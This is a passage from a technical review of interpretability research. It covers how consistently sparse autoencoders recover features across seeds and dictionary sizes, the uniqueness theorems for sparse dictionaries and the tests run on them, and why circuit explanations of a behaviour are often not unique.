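| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

With 40 active atoms per run, two runs share about 8 atoms at an overlap of 0.11, about 23 at 0.40, and about 31 at 0.63.

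On synthetic data, the changes took SAE runs from near-total disagreement to almost perfect agreement. Part of the gain came from the choice of data, because the true coefficients were often negative and a standard TopK SAE cannot represent those without a separate atom for the opposite direction. The rest came from the encoder. Once negative coefficients were allowed, the dictionaries from different runs matched well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the codes overlapped by only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes for the same dictionaries with a classical sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.91. So codes can be unstable even when the atoms are stable, and this can happen without the artificial dictionary of the impossibility theorem.

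On Pythia, by contrast, allowing negative coefficients helped most, and the isometry penalty then reduced the overlap. The five-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least stable codes. On DINOv2, an image model, the isometry penalty gave the highest overlap, 0.59, and the five-step encoder again gave the lowest, 0.36.

Greater stability did not make the SAEs clearly more useful either. In tests on Pythia, all four versions detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. The standard version was best at removing spurious correlations from a classifier.

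The positive theorem does not apply to these SAEs because their reconstruction errors are far above its limit. For activations of length one and 40 active atoms, that limit is at most about 0.007, even if the atoms active together are exactly perpendicular. The most accurate SAE on Pythia had a typical error of about 0.38. The synthetic runs that agreed almost perfectly had an error of about 0.03, which also exceeds the limit, so runs can agree without meeting the theorem's conditions.

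Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement on real activations is mostly an optimisation problem, in which training runs end in different places although a better and more stable solution exists. They also acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small to represent the activations adequately. The activations may also have several sparse descriptions that are about equally good, in which case better training would not make the runs agree. The Pythia experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows the model's true features.

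## What repeated training of sparse autoencoders shows

If a layer has canonical features and SAEs find them, retraining an SAE with a new random seed should give the same dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary should add atoms without changing the ones already there. Researchers have tested both predictions on language models, and neither fully holds.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The order of the units in an SAE is arbitrary, so they had to match units before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder weights, which determine when each unit is active.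 They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this test, two TopK SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 units, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

A stricter threshold would lower these figures. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so they are clearly different, but random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The exact threshold matters less than it might, because most pairs were either close or nearly unrelated. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two pairings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

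The overlap between runs also depends on the type of SAE and its settings. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of units matched between smaller ReLU SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding units or letting more of them be active at once reduced it.

At least some of the unmatched units are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell active from inactive examples about 87% of the time. The unit's assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in each had no match in the other eight.

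### Why other studies find more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that SAEs can be much more stable from run to run. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and report a score of 0.80. This score is the average similarity of matched atoms, not the share of features that match. If 60 of 100 atoms matched perfectly and the other 40 had a similarity of 0.3, the average would be 0.72 and 60% of the atoms would be above 0.7. If all 100 had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be almost the same, but none would be above 0.7.

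Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best case than to the typical one. Agreement was higher for common features, with an average similarity of 0.51 for units active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most active ones. Similar units usually had similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched units' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

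TopK SAEs were among the most stable types in these experiments, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than ReLU SAEs. The studies differ in model, dictionary size and tuning, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. The number of active units can affect stability more than the type of SAE does. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 units were active, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active.

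Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, 75% of them did, but few atoms were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

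| Study | Model | SAE units | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share matched on atoms and encoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | Share matched on atoms and encoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of matched atoms | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that an atom reappears | 75% |

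Some agreement between SAEs comes from a shared seed and not from the model. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. This may have inflated an earlier study's success in matching features between layers.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary often produces feature splitting. In an example Leask and colleagues take from Bricken and colleagues, an SAE had one unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, this unit split into three: one responded to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to encoded ASCII characters.

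Absorption is a related problem, in which a general unit stays inactive on some inputs that fit its description because a more specific unit covers them. Suppose an SAE has a unit for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The atom for "lion" can include the direction for starting with L, so the general unit can stay inactive on "lion" and one fewer unit is active. Someone who reads the general unit as "starts with L" will be wrong about "lion". Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because longer training increases both absorption and agreement between seeds.

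Leask and colleagues devised a test called stitching to find out whether larger SAEs merely split the features of smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction unit, and it can replace similar units in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each unit by whether its similarity to any unit in the smaller SAE reached 0.7.

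Of the 1,536 units in one SAE, 879 had a close match in the SAE half its size and 657 did not. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was unusually inaccurate on text where that unit was active.

This shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but not that every SAE must be. A large enough dictionary might still contain every feature, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured. The experiments did not reach that size, since doubling the dictionary from 49,152 to 98,304 units still cut the squared error from 1.21 to 1.14.

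Leask and colleagues also tested whether the atoms of a large SAE are indivisible. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the first one's 49,152 atoms to rebuild each atom from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The meta-SAE split the atom for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

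Training for sparsity favours such compounds in large SAEs. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six atoms can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine atoms, one for each combination, only one has to be active. A larger SAE can therefore replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square" even if the network never treats the pair as a unit.

The meta-SAE shows that many atoms are roughly sums of more general ones, but it accounts for only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even a direction that is a sum of others can have its own role in the network, for example if a later neuron uses it to retrieve facts about relativity. Testing for such a role would require intervening on the network, not just on the dictionary.

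Agreement between seeds also does not guarantee that a dictionary is complete or that its features are indivisible. Paulo and Belrose cite Leask and colleagues' work, among other studies, for overlaps above 90%, so even a dictionary that training reproduces almost exactly may miss some features and contain others that can be broken down further.

### Nested and ordered SAEs

Nested SAEs, or Matryoshka SAEs, are designed to keep general features from splitting or disappearing. They are trained to reconstruct each activation from the whole dictionary and also from smaller subsets containing only the dictionary's first atoms. Because the early atoms must reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the later ones, this training favours general features such as "punctuation mark" over specific ones such as "comma".

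Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extend the nested SAE in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. A nested SAE uses only a few list lengths, so atoms added at the same step are interchangeable. Their ordered SAE uses every length, which gives each atom its own rank. On artificial data with 100 true features, its atoms had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true features, against about 0.5 for standard and nested SAEs. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than nested ones for the earliest atoms, but less over the whole dictionary.

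In a further test on Pythia-70M, Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two text collections from the same seed, and their atoms had an average similarity of about 0.8. They suspect this is partly because the later atoms barely move from their starting points.

They also state a theorem that the best ordered SAE recovers the true atoms exactly if the dictionary meets the spark condition for unique codes, but the theorem fails in simple cases. Suppose every activation has length one and lies along one of two atoms 20 degrees apart, each equally often. With the true dictionary, the first atom alone leaves half the activations unreconstructed, for an average squared error of 0.5, and both atoms together leave no error. If the one-atom and two-atom reconstructions count equally, the loss is 0.25. A single atom halfway between the two reconstructs every activation with a squared error of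 0.03, so training would lead to that atom instead. Ordering narrows the choice of dictionary, but it can also merge distinct features.

### Neurons and representational atoms

In their November 2026 study of representational atoms, Hu and colleagues also compared neurons with the features of public SAEs. The SAEs usually beat neurons on the stability score, which measures how unambiguous a dictionary's codes are, but reconstructed activations less accurately. A new type of SAE did best on both measures. Its units are active only if their response passes a positive or a negative threshold.

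The stability score depends heavily on how many atoms are active. With 50 active atoms, Hu and colleagues' condition requires overlaps below about 0.01. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, about 37% of pairs of random directions would meet this condition, and the TopK SAE trained on Wikipedia text scored 39%. So its low score mostly reflects the choice of 50 active atoms, and is weak evidence about whether training found good directions. The theorem behind the new design shows that suitable weights exist if the true atoms meet certain conditions, but not that training will find them.

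Higher scores were associated with more coherent meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, data set and SAE type. But the atoms rarely matched human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared them with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, a dictionary annotated by experts. They matched only about 1% of these units to a single atom, and most units required more than six.

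### Three explanations for the disagreement

Nelson and colleagues' results left three possible explanations for such disagreement between runs: the SAEs are poorly optimised, many dictionaries are equally good, or the SAEs are too small to represent the activations. If they are too small, each run may find a different sample from a larger set of features.

Paulo and Belrose favour the explanation that training can get stuck in one of the many local minima of an SAE's loss. Longer training increased overlap in their experiments, which supports this, and agreement in Song and colleagues' experiments was still rising for some SAEs when training ended. But with 256 active units, the share of stable features stayed near zero regardless of training length. Among Nelson and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia, those that reconstructed activations most accurately also agreed least. If poor optimisation were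 the whole problem, we would expect the runs with the lowest loss to agree most. Researchers could test this by training many SAEs and comparing only those with the lowest loss.

If each run finds a different sample of a larger set of features, that would explain why some unmatched units are meaningful, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. Song and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. When SAEs had 80 atoms for 800 true features, the average similarity between runs was only 0.60. However, larger dictionaries should then overlap more, since each would hold more of the full set. Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. Pooling more runs should also bring the share of unmatched units toward zero. The share fell from 58% with two runs to 35% with nine, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

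Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence that many dictionaries are equally good. The atoms that rarely reappear across training runs lie mostly in a region of activation space that the runs share, so different runs seem to divide the same region in different ways. This resembles the symmetric cloud of activations, where the data determine a plane but no particular directions within it. In artificial data with this structure, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. In GPT-2, however, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising.

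Extra atoms can also lead SAEs to learn different dictionaries even when the true features are unique. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 atoms for 80 true features, the SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but their agreement with each other was only 0.77 because nothing determined what the spare atoms should learn. Agreement between runs can therefore be low across the whole dictionary even when every run finds the same core features.

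Stitching together autoencoders that differ in seed, rather than in size, would help distinguish these explanations. If each run learned a different sample of features, adding an unmatched unit from another run should improve the reconstruction. If the runs divided the same region differently, adding the unit should usually make the reconstruction worse, because the same information would be counted twice.

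Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE. Removing unstable units from an ordinary SAE also did little harm, even when they removed four times as many as they did stable units, to compensate for the unstable units' lower activity. Most of the unstable units responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. These results suggest that the reproducible atoms carry most of the information. However, further training made some atoms in the pooled SAE less reproducible, so the unstable directions have some use.

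### Can benchmarks tell good dictionaries apart?

To show that two dictionaries are equally good, we need a reliable measure of quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, and found serious problems with two. One measures how well an SAE helps to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test. Nelson and colleagues' standard SAE did best on a test of this kind, so that result is weak evidence against their more stable versions. The other faulty test measures whether removing selected units affects one concept without affecting related ones. In some settings, its scores fell as training continued.

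Similar SAEs are hard to distinguish even with better tests. Chanin trained four variants of a nested SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

The most reliable family of tests checks whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few SAE units. On artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% on one version of this test, but the average similarity between an SAE's atoms and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries can therefore get nearly the same score on a good benchmark even though one matches the true features much better.

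## A uniqueness theorem for sparse features and its tests

A layer may have a unique dictionary even if training runs disagree, because training may fail to find it. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues assumed that a sparse dictionary exists, proved that no equally economical dictionary can replace it, and derived predictions that researchers can test with SAEs. Jon Kleinberg, one of the coauthors, had published the impossibility theorem for clustering in 2002.

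### The assumptions

In this theory, a dictionary consists of m unit-length atoms and a rule that gives every input a code with at most k positive entries and zeros elsewhere. The atoms must satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property for vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries, so that each activation has only one such code.

Peng and colleagues start by assuming that some dictionary of M atoms reproduces the layer's activation exactly for every input, with at most K atoms active at once. They call the dictionary's features atomic.

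The uniqueness theorem also requires the data to be K-rich. For every set of K atoms, the codes that use only those atoms must not all lie in a finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces. When K = 2, every two atoms must sometimes occur together, and the ratio of their strengths must take infinitely many values.

### What the theorem rules out

Suppose the data are K-rich, and another dictionary, with m atoms and at most k active, also reproduces every activation exactly. Theorem 1 has three consequences:

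- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their atoms.
- If m is smaller than M, some input needs at least 2K active atoms.

For example, if the atomic dictionary has 10,000 atoms with 20 active at a time, an exact dictionary with 9,999 atoms must sometimes use 40. Classical uniqueness theorems compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, whereas this theorem lets both vary.

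Peng and colleagues explain the idea by comparing atoms to words. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk". The vocabulary still has two words, and describing a lone tree now takes both instead of just "tree".

For almost every choice of atom directions, using a smaller dictionary far more than doubles the number of atoms that must be active for some input. If the smaller dictionary has m atoms instead of M, and m is still greater than the dimension d of the space, then the number of active atoms k must be at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M for some input. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need at least 309 active atoms for some input.

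The theorem does allow other exact dictionaries with M or more atoms. If k = K, they are harmless, because the proof implies that a larger dictionary must contain all the original atoms and never use the spare ones. But if the analyst allows one more active atom, the dictionary is no longer unique. Let a₁ be the atom for "tree" and a₂ the atom for "sidewalk", and replace a₂ with an atom in the direction of a₂ − ½a₁. Since

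a₂ = (a₂ − ½a₁) + ½a₁,

the new dictionary still reproduces everything with positive coefficients, and it has the same number of atoms. The only cost is that a sidewalk without a tree takes two active atoms instead of one. If the atoms are spread out enough, this dictionary also meets the isometry condition for K + 1. The atomic dictionary is therefore canonical only if we insist on the smallest possible number of active atoms.

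### How the proof matches atoms

Every input built from any given K original atoms also has a code in the new dictionary, so its activation lies in one of finitely many subspaces, each spanned by k new atoms. Because the data are K-rich, one of these subspaces must contain the whole K-dimensional space spanned by the K original atoms, so k must be at least K. If k = K and m = M, the two spaces coincide, and the intersections of such spaces for different choices of K atoms give the individual atoms, as the intersecting planes do in the classical theorem.

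The hard part is to show that m is at least M whenever k is less than 2K. Peng and colleagues connect each original atom to the new atoms needed to write it. If they can pair every original atom with a different new atom connected to it, there must be at least as many new atoms as original ones. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, such a pairing exists if every set of original atoms connects to at least as many new atoms as it contains. Two facts are available about small sets:

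- Any 2K or fewer original atoms are linearly independent, so they connect to at least as many new atoms.
- Any K or fewer original atoms lie in a space spanned by k new atoms, so they connect to at most 2K − 1.

The new step is to prove that these two facts are enough for sets of every size. Take K = 2, and let C be a smallest set of original atoms with too few connections. By the first fact, C has at least five atoms. If we leave one out, the rest pair up perfectly with the new atoms connected to C. We can use these pairs to join the atoms of C into a tree, where each link stands for a different new atom connected to the atoms at both ends of the link.

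We now take a piece of the tree with five atoms and four links, and colour its atoms black and white so that linked atoms have different colours. One colour has at most two atoms, and every link touches one of them. These original atoms therefore connect to at least four new atoms, but by the second fact they can connect to at most three, so C cannot exist.

Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final versions, and verified the results in Lean.

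### Smaller dictionaries find common atoms first

No SAE reproduces activations exactly. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Now consider any dictionary with m atoms, at most K active, and a squared error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It must contain a close match for every atom with

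pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M.

A dictionary of just the m most common atoms would have an average squared error of at most K · T(m). A near-optimal dictionary must do about as well, so it cannot miss an atom common enough to cause a larger error. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. The theorem assumes that the strengths of active atoms vary over a continuous range and that no atom always accompanies another, since two such atoms could not be separated using the data.

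Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, which is a vanishing share of a large dictionary. The constant C in the proof is a bigger limitation. For K = 32, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the proof guarantees nothing about SAEs of realistic size.

SAEs did far better in simulations with 4,096 true atoms in 512 dimensions and eight atoms active at a time. About 95% of the units in smaller SAEs had a match with a similar activation pattern in every larger SAE.

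### Parents and children

A third theorem deals with hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "poodle" is active only when its parent, "dog", is active too. The directions are then not unique. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_dog a_dog + z_poodle a_poodle = (z_dog + λz_poodle) a_dog + z_poodle (a_poodle − λa_dog).

This is the same substitution as with the tree and the sidewalk, but here it needs no extra active atom, because "dog" is active anyway. The two descriptions still agree on which inputs activate each feature. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a large enough dictionary contains units with the right activation patterns for common parents and their children.

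This leads to the prediction that, in feature splitting, an atom covering a whole category can disappear as the dictionary grows and return when it grows further. If a dictionary has only one atom to cover pets, cats and dogs, the best choice is a mixture that is active for all of them. With two atoms, the best choices are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no single atom covers every pet. With three, the dictionary can have separate atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", so one atom covers every pet again.

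The parent returns only if its strength varies separately from the child's. If the ratio of their strengths were constant, the two combined atoms would reproduce every input exactly with only one active at a time, and a third would add nothing. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case. The theorem also limits the number of active atoms without penalising their strengths, so it does not conflict with Dorrell's proof that nested features are never optimal under the usual sparsity penalty.

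The theory makes three predictions that SAEs can test:

- Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
- Sufficiently large SAEs should contain both parents and children, even if the parents disappear at intermediate sizes.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. These models turn each text into a single vector, with 3,072 entries in the first model and 4,096 in the second, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Using about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 units. The smallest SAEs had 32 units active at a time and the largest had 128. Two atoms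 counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

| SAE units (active) | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Same test with 128 active, Gemini | Same test with 128 active, Nemotron | Matched after a change of seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% | 92% |
| 4,096 (32) | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% | 87% |
| 32,768 (64) | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% | 54% |

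About 70% of the units in the 4,096-unit SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with narrower ones. Common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 units, a randomly chosen persistent unit was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one at least 80% of the time.

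The smallest SAEs have a lower share of persistent units than SAEs with 4,096 units, even though they should contain the most common atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest that such results occur because small SAEs learn mixtures, which they call molecules. One unit in a 4,096-unit SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate units for these.

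When the seed changed, only 54% of the units in a 32,768-unit SAE had a match, not much more than the 48% that persisted in larger SAEs. This result is compatible with the recovery principle, which guarantees nothing about rare atoms, but it means that nearly half the units in such an SAE might not be atoms.

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 units on the full collection and on four subsets. Two of the subsets divided the sources into those based on Wikipedia and the rest, and the other two divided them at random. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of SAEs, compared with at most 15% of principal components, whose median was 1%. Principal components are a weak baseline because those with nearly equal variances are unstable. Retraining on the same data is a stricter comparison. Agreement was then 87% at 4,096 units and 54% at 32,768,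 so changing the data probably reduces agreement beyond the effect of a new seed.

The third test used categories with known hierarchies: words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by biological classification. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the SAE unit that best identified its members in half the examples, then scored that unit on the other half. At every level, average scores were highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 units. This is only modest evidence for the theory, because a larger SAE offers more units to choose from.

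Some parent features did disappear and return. In the Gemini SAE with 512 units, the unit for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 99% of those beginning with "as". At 2,048 units, the best unit for "a" covered only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words, and other units covered the rest. At 131,072 units, coverage rose back to 95% and 98%, and "ab" and "as" also had their own units.

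However, the larger SAEs also had more active units. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active units in the smaller SAEs, the parent no longer disappeared temporarily. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from too low a limit on active units. The experiments therefore support the claim that one dictionary can hold both parents and children, but they do not show that dictionary size makes parents vanish and return.

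An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicted that SAEs trained on different embedding models would share features. The theorems do not imply this, because each concerns a single model. Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for their two models and found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 units, or 8%, had a match in the other SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7.

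### Do real activations meet the assumptions?

The first assumption is that an exact sparse linear description exists. Theorem 1 does not rule out a different dictionary that fits almost as well. The recovery principle allows for errors in the learned dictionary, but it still requires that some dictionary describe the data exactly.

Some representations look more like smooth curves than combinations of separate atoms. For example, a model's vectors for the days of the year often form a circle when projected onto a plane. Peng and colleagues argue that separate atoms can produce such shapes. They recovered a similar shape using only the strengths of twelve month-related SAE units, without the units' directions, and did the same for colours with eight units. But they chose these units by inspection, and a set of atoms that can rebuild a smooth curve isn't necessarily the only one that can.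 Another eight colour units, centred on slightly different hues, might work just as well.

K-richness is even harder to satisfy. An atomic dictionary with 131,072 atoms and 128 active at a time, like those of the largest SAEs, would have about 10⁴³⁹ combinations of 128 atoms, and every one would have to occur. Many cannot, including any that contain "poodle" but not "dog". A model that reads texts of limited length also has only finitely many possible inputs, and no finite set of inputs can be K-rich when K is 2 or more.

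Part of the uniqueness result holds without this assumption. The recovery principle requires only that each atom in any pair sometimes occurs without the other, and that the atoms' strengths meet its conditions. In a dictionary with all M atoms, T(M) is zero, so the guarantee covers every atom that occurs, and no other dictionary with M atoms and K active can be exact. But continuously varying strengths are also an idealisation for a finite set of texts, and hierarchies violate the condition on pairs.

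The third assumption is that the analyst knows K. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a measure to help find the right number of active units and concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too few. Peng and colleagues did not estimate K for their embedding models. When they changed the number of active units from 32 to 128 in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 units, 28% of its atoms no longer had a match. Their simulations suggest that small errors in K do little harm, but using the same K for a two-word title and a long paragraph may be wrong.

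An SAE could also compute the wrong codes even with the right atoms and the right K. The number of dimensions needed to read every feature with a weighted sum grows roughly with K². Garg and colleagues found that it doesn't help much to add a constant and a nonlinearity to each readout, as an SAE's encoder does. For K = 128, K² is 16,384, more than five times the number of dimensions in Gemini's vectors. This is a reason to doubt that the SAEs' one-step encoders could recover every code, but it is not proof that they fail, because the exact requirement depends on the permitted error and covers the worst case.

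The last assumption is that results from embedding models carry over to models that generate text. Peng and colleagues describe tests on residual streams as a natural next step. Embeddings may be a favourable case because they come from the end of a network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2's residual stream, stable features became more common in deeper layers. An embedding is also the model's final output, so no later layers can use its features. The tests therefore cannot show whether a generative model computes with the features an SAE finds.

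### How the two theorems fit together

Kleinberg's clustering theorem and Theorem 1 concern different problems, although their conclusions seem opposed. The clustering theorem is about rules that return a partition for every distance function, and its proof relies on comparing a rule's outputs on different inputs. Theorem 1 applies only to activations that already have an atomic dictionary, and it rules out alternatives to that dictionary.

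A rule that returns the atomic dictionary when one exists, and nothing otherwise, shows that the theorems are compatible. Multiplying all the activations by 10 changes the strengths but not the atoms. Every dictionary that meets the conditions is the output for some activations. If we change the strengths but keep the same atoms and K-rich data, the rule returns the same atoms. On this restricted set of inputs, the rule satisfies natural counterparts of all three clustering axioms.

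It does not satisfy Kleinberg's original Consistency axiom, which permits changes that destroy the sparse structure. Suppose K = 1 and the activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Two atoms are enough, and the first two activations share one. Moving the second activation to (1.5, 0.1) and the third to (0, 3) brings the first two closer together and puts the third farther from both, so Consistency requires the same grouping. But the three activations now lie on different lines through the origin, so an exact dictionary with one active atom per input needs three atoms.

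Restricting the data can also remove the contradiction in clustering. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means satisfies all three of Kleinberg's axioms when the clusters are far enough apart, though the required gaps are very large. Cohen-Addad and colleagues showed that some kinds of separation are not enough for ordinary k-means.

An analyst can measure the gaps between proposed clusters directly, but checking whether a layer has an atomic dictionary is much harder because the true atoms and K are unknown. Peng and colleagues' tests provide indirect evidence. Activations with a stable set of common directions but no exact or complete dictionary might also pass them.

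## Whether a behaviour has a single circuit

A dictionary lists the features at one layer, and a circuit is supposed to show how the network uses them to reach an answer. Most circuit research takes the parts from the architecture, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't need a canonical dictionary. But several different sets of these parts may account for the same behaviour.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

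A standard test case is indirect object identification. A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary" and not "John". Researchers collect many such prompts and pair each one with a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed to choose the right name. If the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges that a circuit could include.

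They then test edges by ablation, which replaces the signal on an edge with zero, its average value or its value on the corrupted prompt. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the output and ablates one edge at a time. ACDC permanently removes an edge if ablating it changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold. The edges that remain are the circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, or train a mask that switches edges on and off.

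A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task with all other edges ablated, and necessary if the model fails with the circuit itself ablated. Researchers also prefer smaller circuits and often measure how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output probabilities. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure averages over all prompts and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model processes every prompt the same way.

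### Why the smallest circuit need not be unique

Suppose two paths, A and B, each send a signal of 1 to the output, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 1. Either path alone is enough, so there are two minimal circuits. An algorithm that tests the paths one at a time and discards any that isn't needed will return whichever path it tests last.

Requiring necessity solves the problem in this case. Ablating A leaves B working, so neither path is necessary alone, and only the circuit containing both meets the requirement. But it doesn't solve the problem when there are three paths that each contribute 1 and the output requires a total of at least 2. Any pair of paths is then sufficient and minimal, and it is necessary because ablating it leaves only one path. Three circuits therefore meet all three conditions.

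### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough that the possible explanations could be listed. They trained the networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

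They tested two strategies. The circuit-first strategy finds a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, then looks for logic gates that match the values of its neurons. The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that track its intermediate steps, including when the experimenters change those neurons' values.

In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the circuit-first strategy found 85 circuits that made no errors. These had about 536 interpretations each on average, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first strategy was tested with only two algorithms and found 159 places where the network perfectly matched one or the other.

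As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The counts are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits.

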